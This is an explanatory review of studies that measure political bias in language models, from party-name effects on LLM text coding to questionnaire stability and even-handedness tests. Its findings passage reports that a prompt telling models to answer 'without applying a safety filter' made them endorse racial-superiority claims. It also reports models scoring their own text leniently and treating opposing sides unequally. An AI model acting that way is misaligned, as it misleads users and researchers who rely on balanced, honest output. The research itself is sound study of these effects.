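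That is plausible, since the survey experts judge parties by more than their manifestos. But an error shared by all three models would produce the same result, and a mismatch between the scales might too, because the models' scale had no separate neutral midpoint. Having experts score the same sentences would help separate these explanations.

### The same statement under different party names

The clearest evidence that errors depend on the party comes from experiments that change only the party name attached to a statement. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, first did this with people. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and randomly added one of four party names or none. A sentence might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration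 policy" even if another party had written it. Ten coders decided whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave two GPT models and two Llama models the same statements and instructions. Each model labelled all five versions of every statement, so at most one version named the true author. The test measures support for immigration instead of left-right placement, but the two are close because supporting immigration counts as left on the social policy scale.

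The table shows how adding a name changed the models' labels, in percentage points. The last column gives the resulting change in average score, counting negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1.

| Name added | Positive labels | Negative labels | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 | +0.25 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 | +0.12 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 | −0.33 |

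The party names would therefore put the Greens and the Freedom Party 0.58 points apart on a scale two points long, even if their manifestos were identical. The name of the centre-right People's Party also made labels more negative, but this effect was smaller and was not statistically significant in every analysis.

When the models were told not to take the party into account, the names of the two left-wing parties raised the share of positive labels even more than before. This is a concern for the environmental scores, because Corti and Siraj put each party's name above its sentences and relied on a similar instruction. They plan to repeat the scoring without the names.

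The effect also depends on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. Adding a party name changed the GPT models' labels somewhat, but the choice of party made no systematic difference. A name apparently matters most when the party is well known for its position on the issue.

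The influence of party names may also depend on the amount of text. Removing them from Benoit and colleagues' manifesto summaries hardly changed the parties' relative positions, but a name could affect the score of a single ambiguous sentence much more.

Other experiments tested whether models support a message, rather than where they place it politically, and found that naming a source changes their answers. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a model played the part of various Spanish citizens and reacted to posts by party leaders. Naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with leaving the post anonymous. Naming Santiago Abascal, who leads the far-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000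 assessments from four models. The models agreed closely with one another when they did not know who had written a statement, but all four agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a Chinese person.

### Bias or reasonable inference?

A model can sensibly use the party's name when a sentence is ambiguous. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could promise help or threaten deportation. A reader who knows the author is more likely to guess the meaning.

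Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The party's name is useful evidence of what the party probably meant. But if the researcher wants to measure only what the text says, including the name lets the party's reputation affect the score, and the researcher can no longer use the score to check that reputation independently.

A party's reputation distorts its scores most when the party changes position. Suppose a party's reputation puts it at 4, and its manifesto moves from 4 to 2. A scorer that weights the text and the reputation equally will report a move from 4 to 3, half the real change. Such a scorer would understate Labour's move to the centre between 1987 and 1997.

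Human coders make the same inference, but less often. In the Austrian experiment, they labelled statements attributed to the Greens more positively and statements attributed to the Freedom Party more negatively. The names of the two mainstream parties had no effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found signs that the coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous.

The models responded to party names more rigidly than human coders did. Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements that GPT-4o had called neutral when anonymous changed 18 per cent of the labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed about as many neutral labels to positive as to negative. When the Freedom Party's name was added to a statement that had seemed negative when anonymous, the models called it negative nearly every time, while people did so 80 per cent of the time.

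Human labels also vary with the labeller's politics. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that annotators' political identity was associated with significantly different labels for US images and for Dutch text.

### The pull towards the centre

Many models use the middle category too often. Kennedy and colleagues asked nine models to classify 12,000 news articles, labelled left, centre and right in equal numbers. All the commercial models and several of the open ones called too many articles centrist. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label for 48 per cent of articles, when guessing would have matched about 33 per cent.

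Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models cautious about political labels, but they did not test this. The articles may also be part of the explanation, since a report labelled "left" can contain little slant for a model to detect.

Ordinary mistakes can also look like caution. On a scale from 1 to 5, any error on a text at 5 must move it to the left, and any error on a text at 1 must move it to the right. Suppose a model gives the correct score 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Texts at 5 will average

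0.80 × 5 + 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 4.5

and texts at 1 will average 1.5. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 3, although the model has no preference for the centre. Probability-weighted means have the same weakness, because any doubt about an extreme text pulls its mean inwards.

In a study of parties, compression makes radical parties look more moderate than they are. A researcher can check for it by dividing the spread of the models' scores by the spread of the experts' scores, one of Corti and Siraj's measures. A ratio well below 1 suggests compression. But if the experts judged parties by reputation, a low ratio may partly reflect the manifestos themselves, which tend to give more centrist positions than expert surveys do.

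Models can also exaggerate political differences. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) studied how an article's tone towards a politician or party affects the label it receives. Articles warmer towards Donald Trump tend to get labels further to the right. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, moving from a fairly cool article to a fairly warm one shifted the human experts' labels by an estimated 0.14, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.26 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.32. After further training for the task, GPT-4o-mini's shift fell to 0.16.

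These figures are estimates from existing articles, since Chatterjee did not rewrite any article to change its tone. Llama also measured the tone, which might have inflated its own result, but that can't explain why GPT-4o-mini reacted so strongly as well. The same model could make both kinds of error, calling most articles centrist but shifting its score too far when a strongly partisan name appears, so a single correction for "left bias" or "centre bias" would not be enough.

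### Several models as raters

Researchers can compare scores from several models, as expert surveys compare scores from several experts. Averaging the scores reduces the models' independent errors but not the errors they share. If every model scores texts half a point too far left, the average will also be half a point too far left, however closely the models agree.

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, built such a panel from nine models to place 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on 16 issues. The models relied on their training and read no party documents, so the study tests what they had learned about the parties more than how they interpret text. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, and stayed at that level as the panel grew from five models to nine.

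Gara stresses that this agreement shows only that the scores are reproducible. When one model rescored 117 of the same party positions from cited documents, its new scores correlated only 0.65 with its old ones and differed by 3.7 points on average, on a scale from −10 to +10. Switching models typically changed a score by only about 2 points, so the panel's agreement apparently did not reflect what the documents said.

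Gara also looked for a shared national slant by comparing the five American models with the four Chinese ones. On every issue, the average gap between the two groups was at most a third of a point larger than the gap within them. This makes a specifically American error less likely, but the comparison would miss an error common to all nine models. The study lacks scores from independent human coders.

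Some apparent model errors come from unclear questions. Adding definitions moved the scores of two of the models by 1.8 points on average and reduced the average gap between the two models from 2.81 to 2.50. One model had scored Israel's Likud party +4 on liberal democracy because Likud takes part in elections, but changed the score to −3 when the definition also covered how a party uses power.

The models still disagreed in some cases despite the definitions. Five models scored Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government, at −9 or −10 for its attitude to the regime, while four scored it between +7 and +8. The models agreed on the facts, but some scored the group's attitude to the old regime and others its attitude to the new one. Averaging the scores would give about −2, which does not describe the group's attitude to either regime.

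A regression can estimate how each model's ratings differ from another's. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rate articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The scale ran from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. For each encyclopedia, they estimated

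rating = baseline + effect of the politician's ideology + judge's offset + remaining error

Mistral was the reference model, with an offset of zero. Claude's offset was 0.35 on Wikipedia and 0.47 on Grokipedia, meaning it rated both as more favourable to politicians than Mistral did. Its offset was larger for Grokipedia, so the gap between the encyclopedias was also about 0.13 points larger in Claude's scores. These offsets can't show which model was more accurate, and the study had no human ratings to check them against.

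The judges differed even more in how often they called an article neutral. DeepSeek did so for 86.9 per cent of articles and Claude for 25 per cent, and all four judges gave the same rating to only 24 per cent. The share of articles rated "biased" therefore clearly depends on the choice of judge, but all four rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia overall.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a more detailed method, a Rasch model, to ratings of hateful comments. It estimates how severe each rater is, then tests whether that severity changes with the question or with the group a comment targets. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the language models less likely to rate a comment as hateful. In a study of manifestos, a similar test could show whether a model scores one party more harshly than the others, if human experts also rated the texts as a baseline.

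### When a model also wrote the text

Researchers increasingly use models to score text that other models have written, for instance to find out whether a chatbot's answers are slanted. The measured slant is the writer's slant plus the scorer's error. If 0 is the true centre, a text with a slant of −0.5 will look neutral when the scorer's error is +0.5.

Political bias in the scoring model is a particular risk when the same model also writes the text. Suppose the model places "neutral" half a point to the left of where experts place it. When asked for neutral text, it will write something at −0.5 on the experts' scale but score it as 0, so the error won't show up in the results.

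To test consistency, O'Hagan and Schein had one model write policies that a politician with a given ideology score might support, and had another model score those policies. The second model's scores matched the original ones well across 18 issues. This shows that the models used the scale in similar ways, but two models that both treated moderately left-wing policies as "far-left" would match just as well.

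The Grokipedia study is somewhat reassuring, because even Grok rated the encyclopedia it had written as more biased than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the slant is in the text. But of the four judges, Grok gave the two encyclopedias the closest scores, with a difference of 0.04 points in average distance from neutral, compared with 0.24 for Claude. Grok may have scored its own writing leniently, or its scores may vary less between articles in general.

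Kennedy and colleagues had their nine models summarise 1,000 news articles from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro, which had written some of the summaries, classified all of them. The table shows the share of summaries it classified as having the perspective the prompt asked for, for each of the five models the study groups as commercial.

| Writer | Left | Centrist | Right |
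|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |

Every model appears worse at writing from the right than from the left. This may be a real difference, or Gemini may be less likely to recognise right-wing writing, or both. Gemini labelled too many of the original news articles centrist, so some of the summaries it labelled centrist may also have been more partisan. The differences between models are more informative because Gemini applied the same standard to all of them, though that standard might suit some models' styles better than others.

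Using more than one judge exposes some of these errors. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three models scored other models' political answers, and pairs of them agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports much closer agreement between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose scores for 27,828 answers correlated at 0.923. But the two judges scored one-word answers differently, so the direction of one comparison, about Grok's answers on Nazism, depended on which judge was used.

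Agreement with people can be even weaker. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average score from three models and the average of three human ratings across 100 answers. The researchers deliberately chose the type of answer on which the models disagreed most, so the correlation probably understates how well the method works in general.

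Using a judge from a different developer removes the most obvious conflict of interest. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, used a Claude model to judge only other companies' models. The researchers then repeated the scoring with a second judge, hid the countries' names, and had two people assess 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The main conclusions held with both judges, and hiding the names made little difference.

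Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, trained a separate classifier to decide whether a model's answer agreed with a political statement. They trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and tested it on another 264. When they kept only the answers it classified with high confidence, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Dropping the other answers removed about a third of the data, which could distort the result if one side's answers were harder to classify.

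## Do tests of a model's politics measure something stable?

Tests have repeatedly found that language models' own political answers lean left of centre. In larger models that can follow instructions, the answers usually still lean left when the wording, answer format or language changes. The size of the lean varies much more, so no single score describes a model's politics.

Most tests of a model's politics are questionnaires. The model agrees or disagrees with political statements, and each answer moves its score left or right. The final score measures the model's political lean.

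### What a stable result requires

Suppose a model agrees that "the government should raise taxes on the rich". The table shows five ways to check whether this is a stable position.

| Change | New prompt | Answer that keeps the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same prompt again | Agree |
| Paraphrase | "Wealthy people should pay more tax" | Agree |
| Reversal | "The government should not raise taxes on the rich" | Disagree |
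| Answer format | The same statement, with a request for a paragraph | A paragraph in favour |
| Language | The same statement in Spanish | Agree |

Reversal is the only check in which the model has to change its answer to keep its position. A model that agreed with every statement would pass the other four, even though its answers would have nothing to do with politics.

Repeating a question can be a weak test of stability, because at a temperature of 0 even a model that is almost evenly split between answers will nearly always give the same one. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that lowering the temperature made larger models' answers less random but more sensitive to the prompt, so the total variation hardly changed. This trade-off was clearest in Qwen 3.

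If a model answers differently when the prompt adds an argument or asks it to play a role, that doesn't necessarily show that its politics are unstable. A person might reasonably answer differently after hearing a good argument, and what an actor says in a role doesn't reveal the actor's own politics.

### When a model agrees with both sides

In a study by Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, that people who refuse work they could do should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a statement from the World Values Survey that the government should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for. Agreeing with the first statement usually counts as right-wing and agreeing with the second as left-wing, though the two are not exact opposites.

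If a model tends to agree with statements from both sides, its score depends on how many the test includes from each. For example, a test might have 100 statements and a score equal to the share of right-wing answers minus the share of left-wing answers, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The table shows three invented models on three versions of the test.

| How the model answers | 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing statements | 50 of each | 30 left-wing and 70 right-wing |
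|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Agrees with 90% of left-wing statements and 60% of right-wing ones | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Agrees with all left-wing statements and no right-wing ones | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first version, the model that agrees with everything gives 70 left-wing answers and 30 right-wing ones, so its score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. It looks left-wing only because most of the statements are. The second model scores left of centre in every version, but five times as far left in the first as in the last. If it agreed with 80 per cent of the right-wing statements instead of 60, its score in the last version would be +0.18, putting it right of centre.

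Faulborn and colleagues avoid this problem by presenting every statement together with its political opposite and by calculating agreement separately for each side:

bias towards a side = share of its statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with

total bias = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2

The model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides, so its total is 0 whatever the mix of statements. The second model has a bias of 0.2 towards the right and 0.8 towards the left, and its total is always −0.3. A total of 0 can have several causes, such as agreeing with everything or giving only neutral answers, so the two separate figures are worth publishing too.

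The Political Compass Test has this kind of imbalance on its social scale. Its owners keep the scoring formula private, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the formula from the results. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine. On the social scale, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, agreement counts towards one end on 31 statements and towards the other on only 12.

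A model that gives the same extreme answer to every statement will therefore get an economic score near zero, but 19 more of its social answers will move the score in one direction than in the other. Each of those 19 moves it about 0.235 points, so the social score should be about 4.5 points (19 × 0.235) from the centre of a scale from −10 to +10. Debevc and colleagues used the exact weights and got 4.36 points. The model would appear to have strong social views even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

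One of their prompts shows how a general willingness to agree can look like a political shift. It told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers before choosing an option, this wording was associated with scores 0.59 to 3.12 points closer to the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants. Without a political role, the models agreed much more with a claim of racial superiority, with praise for one-party states, and with the claim that astrology explains many things. This suggests that they had become more willing to accept any statement, political or not.

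### Forced choices and open answers

Researchers began giving chatbots the Political Compass Test and similar questionnaires soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte described ChatGPT as left-libertarian in 2023. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several later studies with similar results, including one by Rozado in which 24 models gave left-of-centre answers.

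*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) challenged the use of multiple-choice questions to test models' politics. It showed that models answer differently when they must choose a listed option than when they can write freely, and that the wording used to force a choice also changes the answers. A model that would otherwise write a balanced paragraph has to pick "agree" or "disagree", so a slight preference can become a fully left-wing or right-wing answer. People who ask a chatbot about politics rarely restrict its answers this way.

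Faulborn and colleagues designed their test partly to address this objection. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each one, and one of the researchers checked them all. They then introduced the statements in ten ways, only one of which asked for a rating from 1 to 5. They collected three answers to every prompt from each of 11 models, for a total of 88,110 answers.

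No model was clearly on the right. In all three families of open models, the versions trained to follow instructions were further left than the base versions, which had learned only to continue text. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and even the models furthest left were well short of the extreme.

The size of the lean depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. The ranking of the models also differed somewhat between the two. The rank correlations imply that roughly 85 per cent of pairs of models were in the same order on both questionnaires for economic issues, and 80 per cent for cultural ones.

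The base models were far less stable than the instruction-following models. Llama-2-7B scored as moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted with "please respond". The instruction-following models stayed on the left under different introductions, although how far left they scored changed. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 caused larger shifts than the other changes, in no consistent direction.

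Open answers don't always look more moderate. Debevc and colleagues compared models that chose an option immediately with models that wrote an answer first and then chose the matching option. In the second format, scores were 0.65 points further left on economic policy and 0.72 points more libertarian, although both differences could be due to chance. When Qwen models also reasoned at length before answering, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons used only 12 matching prompts per model, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

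A larger comparison tested Qwen models with and without long reasoning. With long reasoning, social scores varied about half as much from prompt to prompt, and economic scores moved 0.33 points to the left on average. The comparison does not show which scores describe the models better. The two modes also used different settings, such as temperature, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changes of wording and language

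In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each model and role, they sampled 300 prompts that varied the language, the instructions, the labels on the options and other features. They also reversed the order of the options and their labels in some prompts, so that a preference for "A" or for the first option would cancel out. They used the probabilities of all four answers, not just the most likely answer.

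The larger models still leaned left and libertarian. Language was one of the strongest influences and often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic scale when it was not playing a role. A shift of 0.8 points in either direction would change that score by nearly a third but leave the model on the left.

The answers to individual statements also show how consistently a model leans. The largest Gemma model's most probable answer was left-wing on 71 per cent of the economic statements, and the largest Qwen model's on 67 per cent, so even these models gave right-wing answers to about three statements in ten. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters, gave left-wing answers 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance. Its average score was close to the centre, but this reflects random answers rather than moderate ones.

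A model's positions on particular disputes can be less stable than its general lean. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, such as who owns Crimea and whether China is justified in governing Tibet. Most of the issues are geopolitical, so the study tests the stability of political answers in general more than the stability of a left-right lean. They phrased each question three ways and took the majority answer. They then added an opposing argument, added arguments from both sides, reversed the question, or translated it into the languages of the countries involved.

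The answer stayed the same under every method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55 per cent. Grok-3-mini's position changed on five issues and Mistral-7B's on 19. The table shows how many positions changed under each method. The last column leaves out the two models that could not answer the translated questions.

| Change to the direct question | Changed positions, nine models | Changed positions, seven models |
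|---|---|---|
| Opposing argument | 45 | 27 |
| Arguments from both sides | 37 | 25 |
| Reversed question | 27 | 15 |
| Local languages | – | 30 |

Language had the largest effect across the seven models, even though only 18 of the 24 issues had translated questions. The comparison slightly favours language, because seven issues had translations into two languages and a change in either counted. Some positions may also have changed by chance, since the temperature was 0.9 and the study did not repeat the direct questions unchanged.

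In 37 per cent of the cases with two languages, a model took opposite positions depending on the language. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a model asked in a country's language draws more on text written by that country's supporters.

Changing the language disrupted the results less in the Political Compass experiment, where it moved the scores but usually kept the political roles in the same positions relative to one another. Territorial disputes may be a special case, because speakers of each language often support their own country, whereas speakers of any one language disagree about taxes and welfare.

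### Comparing models with real parties

Even a perfectly repeatable score only shows where a model stands relative to the test's zero point. On the Political Compass Test, that point reflects choices the test's owners made in 2001, and Debevc and colleagues point out that it need not match the average opinion in any country today.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) compared models with parties instead. They had models vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. On the Spanish motions, models could also abstain. The prompts contained only what each motion proposed and left out its introduction, because introductions often argue for the proposal.

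The researchers fitted a statistical model relating the parties' votes to expert scores of their economic and social policies, then used it to estimate each language model's position on the same scales from its votes. When they left out one party at a time, the method recovered between 81 and 97 per cent of the variation in the expert scores.

In all three countries, the models' votes matched left-wing and centre-left parties most and right-wing and far-right parties least. In the Netherlands and Norway, where the researchers tested rephrased prompts, the new wording changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

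The map of the Netherlands is less clear. On the economic scale, which runs from 0 to 10, the models score near the middle, between about 4 and 6. On the social scale they score about 5 or 6, while the progressive parties score 1 or 2. A model can therefore agree with left-wing parties more often than with right-wing ones and still have an estimated position far from theirs.

A tendency to say yes could also explain part of the agreement. If left-wing parties voted for more of the motions than right-wing parties did, a model that supported every motion would agree more often with the left. The researchers changed the order and names of the voting options, but they did not reverse the motions. Comparing each model's share of votes in favour with each party's would show how serious this problem is. The models were also mostly small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results may not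 apply to current ones.

### What a role can change

The answers a model gives by default, without instructions to take a side, can differ widely from those it gives when a prompt asks for a particular viewpoint. Gemma 3 12B had a default economic score of −2.73, but it scored +6.94 when prompted to answer as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. This range, nearly three quarters of the scale, shows that the model can answer as either side would, but its default lean is still real.

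Asking a model to be moderate may change the strength of its answers more than their direction. When the largest Gemma model was asked to play a centrist, its share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers on economic statements fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share of answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. On social statements, strong answers fell from 57 to 26 per cent, and the share in the libertarian direction hardly changed, from 70 to 71 per cent.

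Some roles were hard for the models to play. When asked to be both authoritarian and left-wing, seven of the eight models gave left-wing answers to an average of 74 per cent of the economic statements, but authoritarian answers to only 48 per cent of the social ones. They almost never refused to answer. One Gemma model, playing this role, rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. Part of the problem may be that the questionnaire's definition of an authoritarian left-winger differs from the model's.

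Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, measured how far prompts could move a model, but not where it started. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared models' answers after left-wing and right-wing prompts. Telling a model in its standing instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most models. Showing a model four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers had more effect, mainly on economic questions, and adding more examples increased the shift.

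Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions, so that "yes" always meant less freedom instead of more. Most models moved further on the reversed questions than on the originals, but in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected. The researchers suspect that the models had been trained on similar questionnaires. The examples may instead have changed how often the models answered "yes", regardless of what the question meant, although each prompt mixed "yes" and "no" examples at random.

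Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved in the expected direction on both versions. In a test that combined the two versions and covered six languages, the two GPT-5 models still moved clearly, while most of the others moved little. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English, so a larger model is not always easier to steer.

A role that changes a model's answers to a questionnaire may have little effect on how it performs other tasks. Debevc and colleagues also asked their models to judge whether online posts were hateful towards groups such as women or Muslims. Political roles that could move questionnaire scores by several points typically changed the average estimated probability of hate by no more than 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1.

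### Even-handedness in written answers

A model can decline to give political opinions and still treat the two sides unequally. It might write three detailed paragraphs for one policy and a few bullet points for the opposing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests for this kind of difference in free text.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to answer without good reason.

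The worst bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias. Strongly charged liberal questions moved the answers further from neutrality than strongly charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If 1 per cent of all answers were political, nearly 1 per cent of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

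Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. When GPT-5 graded the answers, its judgement matched Claude's on 92 per cent of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the gap between the two graders was biggest for Llama 4.

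In 2026 Phan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Center for AI Safety, ran Anthropic's test on newer models and added two measures. They gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the tone and framing are equally fair to both subjects, and "helpfulness consistency" measures whether the answers engage with the requests.

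| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks almost perfectly balanced on the first measure and quite unbalanced on the second. The second is stricter because it checks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way and offered narrower criticisms instead.

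The third measure has a misleading name, because it only averages the helpfulness of all the answers. A model that was half as helpful as possible to both sides would score 50 per cent, even though it treated them identically.

The developer's standing instructions also affect the results, which makes it harder to define a model's default behaviour. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses in its chatbot, which ask for balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's instructions made Claude's tone more consistent but made its answers less helpful by about as much. Researchers who use Claude through a program, without those instructions, may therefore see different behaviour than chatbot users do.

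Most of these scores measure how unequal the treatment is, but not which side benefits. Human readers' judgments give some evidence of that. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics.

### Direction and size

The best evidence for a real tendency is that very different methods give similar results. Faulborn and colleagues found a left lean even after pairing every statement with its opposite, so the uneven mix of statements in the Political Compass Test can't explain their finding. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option as the explanation for their results. Neither problem affects the results from readers who judged written answers. Phan and colleagues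 also cite a study in which 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, more strongly after instruction training, and Faulborn and colleagues found that this training had a similar effect on their questionnaire results.

These results are not fully independent, because the tests often cover the same model families, which were trained on much of the same text. There are also exceptions, including GPT-4 in the study by Faulborn and colleagues, many base models and the smallest Gemma model. A general lean also doesn't predict every position. For example, DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on questions where most other models' answers criticised it.

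A real tendency may also have a cause other than political preference. Fulay and others, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that training models to be truthful moved them to the left. If a questionnaire counts accepting the scientific evidence on climate change as left-wing, an accurate model will score as more left-wing.

Critics of these tests are still right that a single coordinate is misleading. Suppose a model's economic score ranges from −4 to −1 across 300 reasonable prompts. The model leans left on this test under all 300, but one researcher could report a lean four times as large as another's without either making a mistake. Publishing the range and the share of prompts on each side of zero would show both how consistent the lean's direction is and how much its size varies.

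Comparing two models requires more care. If a second model averages −2.2 on the same prompts, the 0.3-point difference is smaller than the shift that changing the language often causes. A researcher who tested one model in English and the other in French could easily rank them in the wrong order, though both would still score left of center.
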